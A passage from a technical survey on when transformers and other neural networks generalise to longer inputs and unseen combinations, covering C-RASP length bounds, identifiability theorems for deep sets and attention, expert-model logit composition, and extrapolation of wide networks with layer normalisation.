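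One of their tasks is counting from one number to another. A RASP-L program can do this by finding the two numbers in the prompt, adding 1 to the latest output and stopping at the second number. A transformer trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens solved this task almost perfectly at length 100. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), no RASP-L program is known for addition, parity or copying strings with repeated tokens, and transformers have difficulty generalising to longer strings on these tasks. Zhou and colleagues changed the format of addition and parity so that short RASP-L programs can solve them, and generalisation improved greatly.

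They present RASP-L as a tool for prediction and do not claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that large, randomly initialised transformers probably mix many computations chaotically, so a task with a short program may still be hard to learn. RASP-L also lacks a complete formal definition, so it is hard to prove that a task has no RASP-L program.

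### C-RASP and a guarantee in the limit

Yang and Chiang's C-RASP, a counting version of RASP, has an exact definition. Each line of a program is true or false at each position in the string. A line can check which token is at the current position, combine earlier lines with "and" or "not", or count the positions so far at which an earlier line was true. It can also add and subtract such counts and compare the result with a constant. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the last position.

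*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a program for balanced brackets nested at most four deep, where a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one. In the version below, #a is the number of a's up to the current position.

1. #a − #b ≥ 0
2. #a − #b ≤ 4
3. The number of positions so far at which line 1 or line 2 is false equals 0.
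4. #a = #b
5. Lines 3 and 4 are both true.

For "abba", #a − #b is 1, 0, −1 and 0 at the four positions. Line 4 is true at the end, but line 1 is false at the third position, so line 3 is false and the program rejects the string. A program's depth is the number of counts nested inside one another. This program has depth 2 because line 3 counts positions where a condition on other counts fails.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. For each n, this learner considers the transformers with a context of n tokens that match the target on every string of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one whose penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty increases with the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It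 also has a term that discourages attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the target, there is a length N₀ such that for every n above N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all strings of up to n tokens.

In the proof, the program puts a single upper limit on the penalty for all n. Only finitely many underlying algorithms stay below this limit, although infinitely many transformers may implement them. Each wrong algorithm makes an error at some length, so once the training strings include all these errors, only correct algorithms remain. This is again identification in the limit. It gives no estimate of N₀, and Huang and colleagues leave finding a practical bound to future work. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension, C\*-RASP, in which the vocabulary may also grow, but that guarantee is asymptotic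 too.

C-RASP programs exist for majority (whether a string has more a's than b's), for balanced brackets of any depth and for the strings aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Huang and colleagues prove that no program exists for parity, even if programs may use some information about positions. They also show that the theorem does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding numbers of any length. In the transformers it covers, only about C log N bits of information can pass from the first N tokens to the computations on the next N, where C does not depend on N. Copying N random binary tokens needs N bits, which grows much faster than log N.

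Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens from 17 simple formal languages. The transformers generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 languages with C-RASP programs and failed on the other four. The researchers chose the training settings using results up to length 100, so only the longer strings give a fair test. The result supports C-RASP as a predictor of generalisation at up to three times the training length, but it does not test the guarantee for all lengths.

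### Bounds for one layer and some two-layer programs

Chen and colleagues calculate bounds for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program. In the one-layer kind, a program accepts a binary string of n tokens with s ones when as − bn − d > 0, where a, b and d are integers between −T and T and a is positive. Majority, for example, is 2s − n > 0. The bound for this kind is a constant times T² tokens, and all the strings up to that length are enough to identify the target.

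In the two-layer kind, the first layer runs K tests at each position, each checking whether the share of ones so far exceeds some fraction. The second layer counts the positions where each test was true, takes a weighted sum of these counts, and compares it with a multiple of n. Here the bound is T raised to a constant multiple of K, so doubling K squares the bound. Chen and colleagues suspect that a length of about T^K is necessary when K is not too large, but they have not proved this.

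These two-layer programs cannot recognise the brackets in the example above, because they can test only shares, not a fixed difference such as 4. Suppose a long balanced string ends in either "aaaaabbbbb", which is nested five deep, or "aaaababbbb", which is nested four deep. In both cases the share of a's stays close to one half, and it exceeds one half at the same positions. Every test therefore gives the same results for both strings, so the program's output is also the same.

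### Turning equations into programs

For C-RASP in general, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no computable bound exists. They use Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations, such as x² = 61y² + 1, whose solutions must be whole numbers. They turn each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution in the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every Diophantine equation, whether it has a solution.

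They first split the equation into small ones of the form x = c, x + y = z or x × y = z, adding new variables for intermediate results. A string represents a choice of values, where the value of x is the number of times x appears in the string, written #x. The program can check x = c by testing #x = c, and x + y = z by testing #x + #y = #z.

C-RASP can't multiply two counts, so for x × y = z the string has to show the multiplication as repeated addition. It starts with the x's. Then, for each y, it has a block that contains as many z's as there are x's, then the y, the same number of Z's and one Y. The capital letters are extra tokens that help the program to compare the blocks. For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is

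xxx zzzyZZZY zzzyZZZY

without the spaces. It has three x's, two y's and six z's. The program makes these checks:

- At every position, #y is equal to #Y or one higher, so the y's and Y's alternate.
- Each x comes before every y and z.
- A z occurs only when #y = #Y, and a Z only when #y = #Y + 1.
- At every y, #z − #Z = #x, and at every Y, #z = #Z.
- At the end of the string, #y = #Y and #z = #Z.

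If the second block had only two z's, #z − #Z would be 5 − 3 = 2 at the second y instead of 3, and the program would reject the string. The printed program omits the final test of #z = #Z, so it also accepts "xxxzzz", which would make 3 × 0 equal to 3. Adding the test corrects the program.

Separator tokens join the strings for the small equations into a single string. To check one part, the program counts only the tokens in that part, which it identifies by the number of separators so far. It also checks that each variable has the same count in every part whose equation contains it.

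An equation therefore has no solution exactly when its program defines the same function as the program that rejects everything. If the length complexity of C-RASP had a computable bound, an algorithm could decide whether any given equation has a solution by comparing the two programs on all inputs up to that length. No algorithm can decide this, so no computable bound exists.

The strings can be extremely long even when a solution exists. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with y > 0 is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A short program can encode this equation and the condition y > 0, but every string it accepts must spell out x², which takes more than 3 × 10¹⁸ tokens. On all shorter strings, the program gives the same answers as one that rejects everything.

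Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that any C-RASP program can be reduced to one of depth two that accepts at least one string if and only if the original does. The result therefore holds for programs of depth two or more. It also holds for transformers with two or more layers that store values in a fixed number of bits but do not round inside attention, because these compute the same yes-or-no functions as C-RASP. Without rounding, attention can compare two counts exactly in strings of any length.

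Izzo, Nichani and Lee nevertheless derived bounds for certain two-layer transformers with unlimited precision. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues explain that these transformers apply only functions with a limited Lipschitz constant at each position. By contrast, all known translations of C-RASP into transformers need a function with sudden jumps. Such a function seems essential for testing whether two counts are exactly equal.

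### Counting up to a threshold

A computable bound exists for the positive fragment of C-RASP, in which programs may add counts but not subtract them. Such a program can test whether #a ≥ 1,000, but not whether #a > #b. Each count therefore matters only up to some threshold. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the length complexity of this fragment is exponential in program size.

The proof of the upper bound replaces each count with statements about order. For example, #a ≥ 3 becomes "there is an a, with another a before it and another before that". This can make the program exponentially longer. An earlier result in logic shows that if a program of the new kind accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most polynomial in the program's size. The proof compares two programs by applying this result to a third program that accepts a string when exactly one of the two does.

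The bound is tight, because some programs can only be identified from strings of exponential length. If a is the only token, the program #a = 1,000,000 accepts only the string of a million a's, though the constant takes just 20 binary digits to write. A learner that hasn't seen a string of that length cannot distinguish this program from one that rejects everything.

The positive fragment computes the same functions as fixed-precision transformers, which also round inside attention. The length complexity of these transformers is exponential in a polynomial of the precision, the width and the number of layers. For example, a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision can test whether a string has at least 2ᵖ a's. For p = 16 the threshold is 65,536, so a learner needs strings at least that long to distinguish this transformer from one that rejects everything.

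| Functions | Measure of size | Length that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | q states | 2q − 2 |
| One-layer C-RASP (restricted form) | constants up to T | a constant times T² |
| Two-layer C-RASP (shares only) | constants up to T, K tests | T to a constant multiple of K |
| Positive C-RASP | program size s | exponential in s |
| C-RASP of depth two or more | program size s | finite, but no computable bound |
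| Context-free grammars | grammar size s | finite, but no computable bound |

The bounds for one-layer and positive C-RASP are both exponential in the length of the program. The T² bound is polynomial in the constant T, but T takes only about log₂ T binary digits to write.

### What an uncomputable bound means

For each size s, some finite training length N(s) is enough, because there are only finitely many C-RASP programs of that size. But N(s) has no computable upper bound, meaning that no algorithm can take any s and return a number at least as large as N(s). For any computable function g, N(s) must therefore exceed g(s) at infinitely many sizes. If there were only finitely many exceptions, we could correct g at those sizes and get a computable bound.

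A learner may still return the right program early, and one that lists programs by size always finds it eventually. But the user has no general rule for deciding when the training strings are long enough. A better training algorithm cannot provide one, because the theorem already assumes complete data and a perfect fit. Such a rule would require extra information about the target, such as that it belongs to a smaller class.

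The theorem concerns the hardest programs of each size, and particular tasks can be much easier. For majority, the one-layer bound is enough if we know that the target is a one-layer program with small constants. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions the strings made by repeating "ab", which lie outside both the one-layer and the positive fragments but still have a small bound. The difficulty also depends on allowing strings of any length. If no input will ever exceed M tokens, M is a sufficient training length, but then there are no longer inputs to extrapolate to. All these results order the data by length, and ordering it differently can change the bound for the same class.

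Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that the need for very long training strings may be one reason why transformers that generalise from 50 to 150 tokens still get worse at greater lengths. This is possible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem for any particular task, because the proof uses programs that encode arbitrary equations, and the tasks in these experiments are much simpler.

Even when a program exists, a guarantee in the limit can be of little practical use. Consider the parity task of recognising strings that have an even number of a's and at most 50 a's. A C-RASP program can test whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, so the theorem of Huang and colleagues applies. Yet Zetzsche and colleagues report that transformers fail to generalise to longer strings on this task. They point out that the program needs 26 tests and that its size grows in proportion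 to the limit on the number of a's. For the counting task of recognising strings with more than 50 a's, a program needs only one comparison, and its size grows with the number of digits in the limit. Their upper bound on the number of training strings needed is exponential in program size, so it is much larger for the parity task. This fits the experiments, in which transformers generalised almost perfectly on the counting task, but an upper bound cannot show that the parity task needs that many strings.

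## Which structural assumptions let a model generalise to unseen combinations and lengths?

If the target reuses the same parts at every length, much shorter training strings can determine its outputs on longer ones. Ahuja and Mansouri prove that strings of two or three tokens can then be enough for restricted versions of several architectures. They assume realizability, unlimited training data, and a trained model with the lowest possible error on those data.

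### A theorem for sums over tokens

Their simplest case is the deep set. Unrestricted deep sets have no guarantee because they include the rival f + c, so Ahuja and Mansouri fix most of the output function, the one applied to the total, in advance. The model adds up a learned vector ψ(x) for each token x, multiplies the total by a learned matrix A and then applies a given invertible function σ, such as the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model's output is

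h(x₁, …, x_t) = σ(Aψ(x₁) + … + Aψ(x_t)).

The true function f has the same form, with B and φ in place of A and ψ. Each token is a vector of n numbers between 0 and 1. Every such vector must occur in training at every position, but only some combinations of these vectors need to occur. The support of the training distribution must also consist of solid regions, without isolated points or thin lines, so that derivatives exist throughout it.

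Under these conditions, the model is correct on every combination of tokens and at every length. The proof for training strings of T tokens has five steps.

1. The model has zero error and both functions are continuous, so h equals f on the whole support. Since σ is invertible, the totals inside it are also equal: Aψ(x₁) + … + Aψ(x_T) = Bφ(x₁) + … + Bφ(x_T).
2. The two totals therefore have the same derivative with respect to any one token. The terms for the other tokens drop out, so Aψ and Bφ have the same derivative at every token value.
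3. Two functions with the same derivative everywhere differ by a constant C, so Aψ(x) = Bφ(x) + C.
4. Putting this into the equation from step 1 gives TC = 0, so C = 0.
5. Hence Aψ(x) = Bφ(x) for every token value, and the totals agree for any list of tokens.

If applying A loses no information, step 5 also implies that the learned representation ψ(x) is a linear map of the true one, φ(x). Ahuja and Mansouri call this linear identification. The learned representation may differ from the true one, but the output matrix compensates for the difference.

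Their multiplication example, with training pairs from a diamond inside the unit square, has this form if φ is the logarithm and σ is the exponential. The logarithm is undefined at 0, so the theorem covers only numbers above some positive limit. Suppose the numbers lie between 0.1 and 1, and the training pairs fill the diamond in this smaller square. If a(x) stands for Aψ(x), the model's output for a pair is e^(a(x₁) + a(x₂)). The diamond contains (0.55, 0.55) and (0.9, 0.55), whose products are 0.3025 and 0.495. The output for (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the diamond, must then be 0.495²/0.3025 = 0.81, the correct product. For three 0.9s the output must be 0.729, although the training data contain no lists of three numbers. No choice of a can produce the rival that adds c in the corners, even though that rival also fits the training data.

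Derivatives with respect to tokens from a finite vocabulary don't exist, so Ahuja and Mansouri instead use labels for one-token strings, which give Aψ(x) = Bφ(x) directly, or for strings made of one repeated token. It isn't enough for each token to appear in each position. Suppose the training strings are only "ab" and "ba", and the true function gives each letter a score of 1 and adds up the scores. A model that scores a as 2 and b as 0 fits both strings, but its total for "aa" is 4 instead of 2.

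### When the output function is also unknown

A second theorem covers models that also learn the output function, as long as this function and its inverse are smooth. It requires the pair of hidden values φ(x₁) and φ(x₂) to range over all real vectors in training. But it also assumes that tokens are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, and any continuous φ is bounded on such vectors. These two conditions contradict each other, so the theorem as stated applies to no case.

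We can't drop the condition on hidden values. Suppose the task is addition and the training lists have at most ten numbers, each between 0 and 1, so their totals never exceed 10. A model could learn a smooth, invertible output function that leaves a total s unchanged up to 10 and turns it into s + (s − 10)² above that. This function fits all the training data, but for a list of twenty 0.9s it gives 82 instead of 18. The theorem can work if the numbers may take any real value and training covers them all, because longer lists then produce no totals that training hasn't covered.

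### Attention and recurrence

Ahuja and Mansouri prove similar theorems for three other architectures. Each has its own restrictions and its own condition on the training data.

| Architecture | Main restrictions | What training must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Deep set | σ fixed | every token value |
| One attention layer | σ fixed, no softmax | every pair of token values, at every two positions |
| State-space model | input, state and output of equal size; invertible matrices | every real vector as first token, and enough linearly independent strings |
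| Recurrent network | the same, with sigmoids | a solid region, with strings of at least two tokens |

In the attention layer, the output at position i depends on the average of ψ(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all positions j up to i. The proof is the same as for deep sets, with pairs of tokens in place of single tokens. Training must therefore contain every pair, and only combinations of three or more tokens can be new. If "blue circle" never occurs, this theorem doesn't apply, although the one for deep sets might. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, which is still far fewer than its 125 trillion triples.

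This form includes several variants of attention, such as linear and sigmoid attention, but not the softmax attention of standard transformers. Softmax divides each weight by the sum of the weights over all tokens, so each pair's contribution depends on the rest of the string.

If ψ can also depend on the distance between two tokens, training strings of 100 tokens contain no evidence about tokens 150 positions apart. Ahuja and Mansouri therefore assume that tokens beyond some distance do not interact, and that the training strings are at least that long. The task of checking whether the last token of a string matches the first violates this assumption.

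A state-space model updates its state by s_t = Λs_{t−1} + Bx_t and computes its output from s_t. Suppose all of these are single numbers, the output is the state itself, Λ is ½ and B is 2. One-token strings show that the latest token has a weight of 2, and two-token strings show that the token before it has a weight of 1. The ratio of these weights gives Λ = ½, so the remaining weights must be ½, ¼ and so on at any length. This conclusion depends on limiting the state to one number. A state of two numbers, the sum of all tokens and the latest token, could produce the weights 2, 1, 1, 1, … and fit the same data.

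The theorem also depends on exact identification. If the true Λ is 1 but training yields 1.01, the weight of a token 100 steps back is 2.7 times too large.

The recurrent network applies a sigmoid after each update. One-token strings determine its input and output matrices up to a reordering of the hidden units, and two-token strings then determine the recurrent matrix Λ. Because the sigmoid is analytic, any solid region of inputs is enough to determine these matrices, but a close fit on that region does not guarantee a close fit elsewhere.

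### Larger classes and fading memory

With fewer restrictions on the architecture, Ahuja and Mansouri prove only that some training length is enough. For a finite class, this resembles the earlier result for goal A2, and they note that the length can be very large. For infinite classes, they assume that a single Lipschitz constant L, valid for strings of every length, limits how fast the output changes with the model's parameters, not its input.

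A finite grid of parameter settings then approximates the whole class to within ε at all lengths. The learner searches the grid for a setting whose average error is at most ε at each training length. Each unsuitable setting exceeds ε at some length, and the grid is finite, so training on all lengths up to some maximum rules out every unsuitable setting. The theorem gives no estimate of that maximum, and Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge that the search is not computationally feasible. With 1,000 parameters between −1 and 1, L = 10 and ε = 0.1, the grid needs at least 10²⁰⁰⁰ settings.

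Attention layers, alone or stacked, can satisfy the assumption because they average over tokens. Deep sets satisfy it if they average too, but generally not if they add. For example, if a model multiplies the sum of its inputs by a parameter θ, changing θ by 0.01 changes the output by 0.1 for a list of ten 1s and by 10 for a list of a thousand 1s. State-space models and recurrent networks satisfy it if the influence of earlier tokens shrinks at every step, so a model that keeps a running total does not. If the influence shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step, a token 100 steps back has about 0.00003 times the weight of the latest one.

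### Experiments with known targets

In Ahuja and Mansouri's experiments, a randomly initialised network labelled 2.56 million sequences, and another network of the same architecture was trained on them. Each token was a vector of 20 numbers, and training sequences had at most ten tokens. The networks were somewhat more complex than the theorems allow, with two hidden layers in the output function, and some of the transformers used softmax attention. The average error stayed between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ at all tested lengths up to 100. A linear map from the trained network's hidden values explained 97% of the variance in those of the labelling network for deep sets and 99% for the other architectures, at both 20 and 100 tokens.

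To test new combinations, the researchers trained only on ten-token sequences in which each coordinate summed to between 4.5 and 5.5, then tested on sequences outside this range. All four architectures had average errors below 10⁻⁵.

Errors grew with length when each number could take only five values. From 10 to 90 tokens, the error rose from 1.7 to 49 millionths for the transformer and from 0.22 to 1.3 millionths for the recurrent network. These are still small errors for outputs between 0 and 1. When the true function was outside the class, the models failed to generalise to longer sequences.

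The longer tests may also have been easier than they look. An average over 100 random tokens varies less than an average over ten, so long random sequences produce few new hidden values in an attention layer. In a deep set, a large total can push a sigmoid so close to 0 or 1 that errors in the total barely affect the output.

### Additive functions and known compositions

If we undo σ in the first theorem, the target is a sum with one term per token. Ahuja and Mansouri cite earlier work by Dong and Ma (2022) on additive functions, which are sums with one term for each feature of the input. If f(colour, shape) = u(colour) + v(shape), then

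f(blue, circle) = f(blue, square) + f(red, circle) − f(red, square),

so three training outputs determine the fourth. Training must also link the values to one another. If it contains only red squares and blue circles, we can raise u(red) by 1 and lower v(square) by 1 without changing either output, which leaves the output for a red circle undetermined.

Additivity fails if one feature changes the effect of another, as when two drugs interact. Šola and colleagues allow some interactions by adding a nonlinear function whose input includes the noise, as in engression. Suppose each of two drugs raises a hidden score by 1, and the response is an increasing function g of the score plus noise. If the noise can reach 2, some patients on one drug have responses as high as g(3), so single-drug data contain information about g(2), the typical response to both drugs. The method requires that the response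 increase strictly with the noise and that the single-drug data cover the relevant doses. It fails if combining the drugs causes an effect that neither triggers alone, such as a chemical reaction between them.

In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023), Wiedemer and colleagues consider a more general form, C(φ₁(x₁), …, φₙ(xₙ)), where C combines the separate components. According to Ahuja and Mansouri, the learner must know C exactly, as well as the value of each φᵢ at some input. Training must still show every value of each component. For phrases, C might be the rule that a "blue circle" is anything both blue and a circle. This rule works for many adjectives but fails for "fake diamond", since a fake diamond is not a diamond. Ahuja and Mansouri do not assume that C is known, although their first theorem fixes σ, which is a limited assumption of the same kind.

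### Predicting from differences

Netanyahu and colleagues convert inputs outside the training range into new combinations of familiar parts. To predict the output at x, they choose a training input x′, called an anchor, such that the difference Δ = x − x′ also occurs between two training inputs. They assume that the correct output is a sum of p products, each multiplying a function of Δ by a function of x′. For squaring, p is 3:

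(x′ + Δ)² = 1 · x′² + 2Δ · x′ + Δ² · 1.

If the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, we can write the test input 1.5 as an anchor of 0.75 plus a difference of 0.75. Both the anchor and the difference occur in training, but never together.

The coverage condition divides anchors and differences into two groups each, which gives a table of four blocks, and training must cover three of them. When p is 1, the fourth entry follows by proportion. If the first row is 2 and 6 and the second row starts with 5, the missing entry is 5 × 6/2 = 15. This calculation becomes unreliable when the top-left entry is close to zero. If that entry is 0.02 with a possible error of 0.01, and its two neighbours are both 0.2, the missing entry could be anything from 1.3 to 4. Netanyahu and colleagues therefore also require the factors to vary in all p dimensions in the first block, by an amount they measure with σ².

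Their theorem limits the mean squared test error to κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) times the training error, if the training error is at most σ²/(4κ). M is the largest possible output, and κ, which is at least 3 by definition, grows as the training data cover the three blocks more thinly. With κ = 3, M = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the factor is 9,225, so a training error of one millionth guarantees a test error of at most about 0.009.

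The assumption fails if the rule changes beyond the training range. For example, measurements of a spring under light loads perfectly fit a formula in which stretch is proportional to load, but the formula fails once the spring deforms permanently. The method also needs a meaningful way to subtract one input from another, which words don't have unless we represent them as vectors whose differences are informative.

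### Dependence on a few earlier tokens

Many predictions may need only a few tokens from far back in the string. For example, a program may use a variable that it last set 5,000 tokens earlier. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) proposes that such sparse dependence helps models generalise to longer strings. In one experiment, a model given recent tokens plus a few selected distant ones predicted about as well as it did with the full context, and better than it did with recent tokens alone. This is consistent with sparse dependence, but it does not show that the model would find the right tokens at distances longer than any in training.

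Sparsity reduces the number of combinations that training has to cover, since only the tokens that affect the answer have to appear together. A learner still needs evidence or an assumption about how to find those tokens in a longer string. Parity is not sparse, because the answer depends on every token. But if the model writes the running answer after each token, each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the latest token. This may be one reason writing intermediate answers helps.

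### Changes that leave the label alone

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that two sets of hidden variables generate each input. The invariant variables c determine the label, while the changing variables s affect only other properties. In a photograph, c might be the kind of animal and s the background or camera angle. The training data must cover the test input's value of c, but its value of s may be new. If the learner can recover c from the input, a classifier that uses only c will still work.

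Kong and colleagues identify two situations in which the learner can recover c, even from a single unlabelled test input.

- If s affects only a limited part of the input, it can change by any amount. A cow is still recognisable if the background changes from a pasture to the moon.
- If s can affect every part, it must stay close to its training values, c must have finitely many values, and inputs with different values of c must be clearly distinguishable. A side view of a cat may be close enough to the training photographs, while a view from behind could be confused with other animals.

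In text, an unfamiliar name would be a limited change, but an unfamiliar dialect would affect nearly every word. The assumption fails when the changing variable hides or alters the information that determines the label. For example, a system that sorts tomatoes by colour may be unable to tell ripe from unripe under orange light.

### Combining the outputs of trained models

Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, combine several language models that each have a different skill. They start with a base model p_b and expert models p₁ and p₂, for example versions of the base model with further training on mathematics and on coding. At each step, the combined model gives the next token a probability proportional to

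p_b × (p₁/p_b) × (p₂/p_b).

Suppose the base model copies a string, expert 1 copies it but replaces A with B, and expert 2 copies it but replaces C with D. When the next letter to copy is an A, expert 2 gives the same probabilities as the base model, so its ratio is 1 and the formula reduces to p₁. The combined model therefore makes both replacements, even though neither expert makes both.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this works if at most one expert differs from the base model at each step. They also consider skills whose use depends on the text so far, such as applying one of two trigonometric identities in a proof. The one-expert condition could realistically fail at a proof step where either identity would be useful, because both experts would then differ from the base model. The theorem holds at any length, but only if each expert performs its skill correctly at that length. Training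 must also have prepared each expert for text partly written by another, which it may never have seen.

When two experts raise the probability of the same token, the formula exaggerates the increase. If the base model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.1 and each expert gives it 0.3, the combined model gives it 0.62. With three such experts, the combined probability is 0.86. This could help explain why Kumar and colleagues saw quality drop sharply with more than two experts, which they attribute to instability around the end of the text.

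With two experts based on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google DeepMind, the combined model scored higher than the coding expert on the coding benchmark HumanEval+ (30.5 against 24.4). It scored lower than the mathematics expert on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K (41.2 against 50.2). If the experts' skills had been completely separate, the combined model would have matched the relevant expert on each benchmark. The nine-point loss on GSM8K suggests that the coding expert interfered.

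### Can training data test these assumptions?

Coverage is the easiest condition to check. For the attention theorem, one can list the pairs of tokens in a new string and search for each pair in the training data. Finding a pair shows that the training distribution covers it, but a missing pair may also be covered and just too rare to have been sampled.

Training data can also refute an assumption about structure. If f is additive, the equation for colours and shapes must hold wherever training contains all four combinations, so a clear violation rules additivity out. One can similarly test the assumptions behind length generalisation by training on strings of up to five tokens and testing on strings of six to ten. If the model fails, either the assumptions do not hold or training did not find a suitable model. Success makes generalisation to twenty tokens more plausible but does not prove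 it, because a rival that adds c only beyond ten tokens would pass the same test.

Linear identification can also be checked by comparing two models from separate training runs. Under the conditions of the deep-set theorem, their values of Aψ(x) must match for every token, because both must equal Bφ(x). If the values differ, some condition of the theorem does not hold or training has not reached zero error. Even if they match, both models may share the same wrong structure, and the comparison cannot rule this out because the true φ is unknown outside artificial experiments.

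For combined language models, one can check the main assumption on each new prompt by counting the experts that differ from the base model at each step. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If two or more experts differ, the theorem does not apply to that prompt. If only one does, the combined model follows that expert, whose prediction may still be wrong.

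## How does a trained network behave far from its training data?

The theorems about structure apply to any model in the class that fits the training data perfectly, however the learner found it. When several functions fit, the output on a new string depends on which one training selects. Training normally uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. For some simple networks, researchers can calculate where this process ends. They can then tell what kind of function to expect outside the support, and therefore which targets the network could get right, but they can't show that the selected function is the true one there.

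### Infinitely wide networks

Let f(x) be a network's output at input x, and let ∇f(x) be the list of its derivatives with respect to every weight. A small gradient step that raises the output at a training input x′ also changes the output at any other input x, by an amount proportional to

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

This function is the neural tangent kernel. In an ordinary network it changes as the weights change. In an infinitely wide network with a suitable random start, each weight moves so little that the kernel stays constant, and we can solve for the result of training. With squared error, a small learning rate and training until convergence, the average output over random starts is

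a₁Θ(x, x₁) + … + aₙΘ(x, xₙ),

where x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs and the numbers aᵢ make the formula match every training label.

The model f(x) = wx has a single weight. Its derivative with respect to w is x, so its kernel is Θ(x, x′) = xx′. If the only training example is x = 2 with label 6, the prediction at x is a × Θ(x, 2) = 2ax for some coefficient a. Fitting the label requires 4a = 6, so a = 1.5 and the prediction is 3x. This one example determines the output everywhere. In the general formula, the training data also determine the output everywhere, which rules out a rival that adds c outside the support. Far from the data, the prediction depends on how the kernel grows as x moves away.

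Production language models are a long way from this limit. They have finite width, and their internal representations change a great deal during training.

### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the output of an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer approaches a straight line along every ray from the origin. At a distance t from the origin, the slope differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by t, where the constant depends on the training data and the direction of the ray.

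The output of a finite-width network must eventually become a straight line along any ray because each hidden unit computes max(0, w·x + b). Along a ray, w·x + b is linear in t, so it crosses zero at most once, and after that the unit contributes either zero or a straight line. The theorem adds a rate of convergence. In experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates, Xu and colleagues found that outputs became almost perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range.

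A ReLU network can extrapolate only targets that are nearly linear along rays. If a network learns x² between −1 and 1 and continues beyond x = 1 with the slope of 2 that x² has there, it predicts 19 at x = 10 instead of 100. Even a linear target needs suitable data. Xu and colleagues prove that the network converges to the right linear function as the sample grows if the support of the training distribution contains a connected region that meets every ray from the origin. If the target is 2x but all training inputs lie between 1 and 2, then 2x and 2 max(0, x) both fit the data, yet they disagree at every negative input. A learner restricted to linear functions would not have this problem, so the network's extra flexibility makes the data requirement stricter.

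A designer can build a task's nonlinearity into the architecture, so that the network only has to learn a linear function. Xu and colleagues propose that this explains why graph neural networks, which compute a vector for each node of a graph from its neighbours, sometimes work on graphs larger than any in training. For example, suppose the task is to find the largest number of connections that any node has. If the network's last step takes a maximum over nodes, the rest of the network only has to count connections, which is linear. If the last step adds over nodes instead, the ReLU units have to approximate the maximum, and the approximation fails outside the training range. Xu and colleagues prove their hypothesis in a simplified case and support it with experiments. The logarithm plays the same role in the deep-set example, where it turns multiplication into addition. In both cases the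 designer has to know the right nonlinearity in advance.

*Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) states that the output of a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid activations approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval in either direction. The rate depends on the weights, so the output may not start to flatten until the input is some distance from the data.

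### Layer normalisation keeps outputs bounded

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying a large input by 1,000 makes almost no difference to later layers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies how this changes the kernel Θ of infinitely wide, fully connected networks. Without normalisation, there are training sets for which the average output grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data. With one normalisation step anywhere in the network, a single constant C bounds Θ(x, x) from above for every input x.

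The bound on outputs follows quickly. For any kernel, |Θ(x, xᵢ)| is at most √(Θ(x, x)Θ(xᵢ, xᵢ)), which here is at most C. The formula for the average output then gives

|average output at x| ≤ C(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

The right-hand side does not depend on x, so the bound holds at any distance from the data. Another version of the bound, corrected here, is M√(Cn/λ), where M is the size of the largest training label and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The version printed in the paper grows only with the square root of M, which cannot be right because doubling every label doubles the prediction. With M = 1, C = 1, n = 100 and λ = 0.01, the corrected bound is 100, so it allows outputs a hundred times larger than the largest label. The bound also applies only to the average over random starting weights, not to each trained network.

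A bounded output can still be wrong. If the target is f(x) = x and the bound is 5, the average prediction at x = 100 is off by at least 95, and the error grows with x. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that continuing a linear trend would be preferable on some data. In their small experiments on sine, linear and quadratic targets, networks without normalisation roughly continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with it levelled off.

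Levelling off can still be the safer choice. In one experiment, networks were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks with normalisation explained 50% of the variance, compared with 31% for the same network without it. On new proteins within the training range, the two scored about the same (59–60% and 58%).

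The guarantee also depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data as well as possible but give arbitrarily large outputs. In the infinite-width limit, gradient descent from a random start does not, on average, end at such weights. A theorem about the hypothesis class alone cannot show this. The result adds little for language models, because next-token probabilities lie between 0 and 1 for any input.

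### Softmax attention spreads out in long strings

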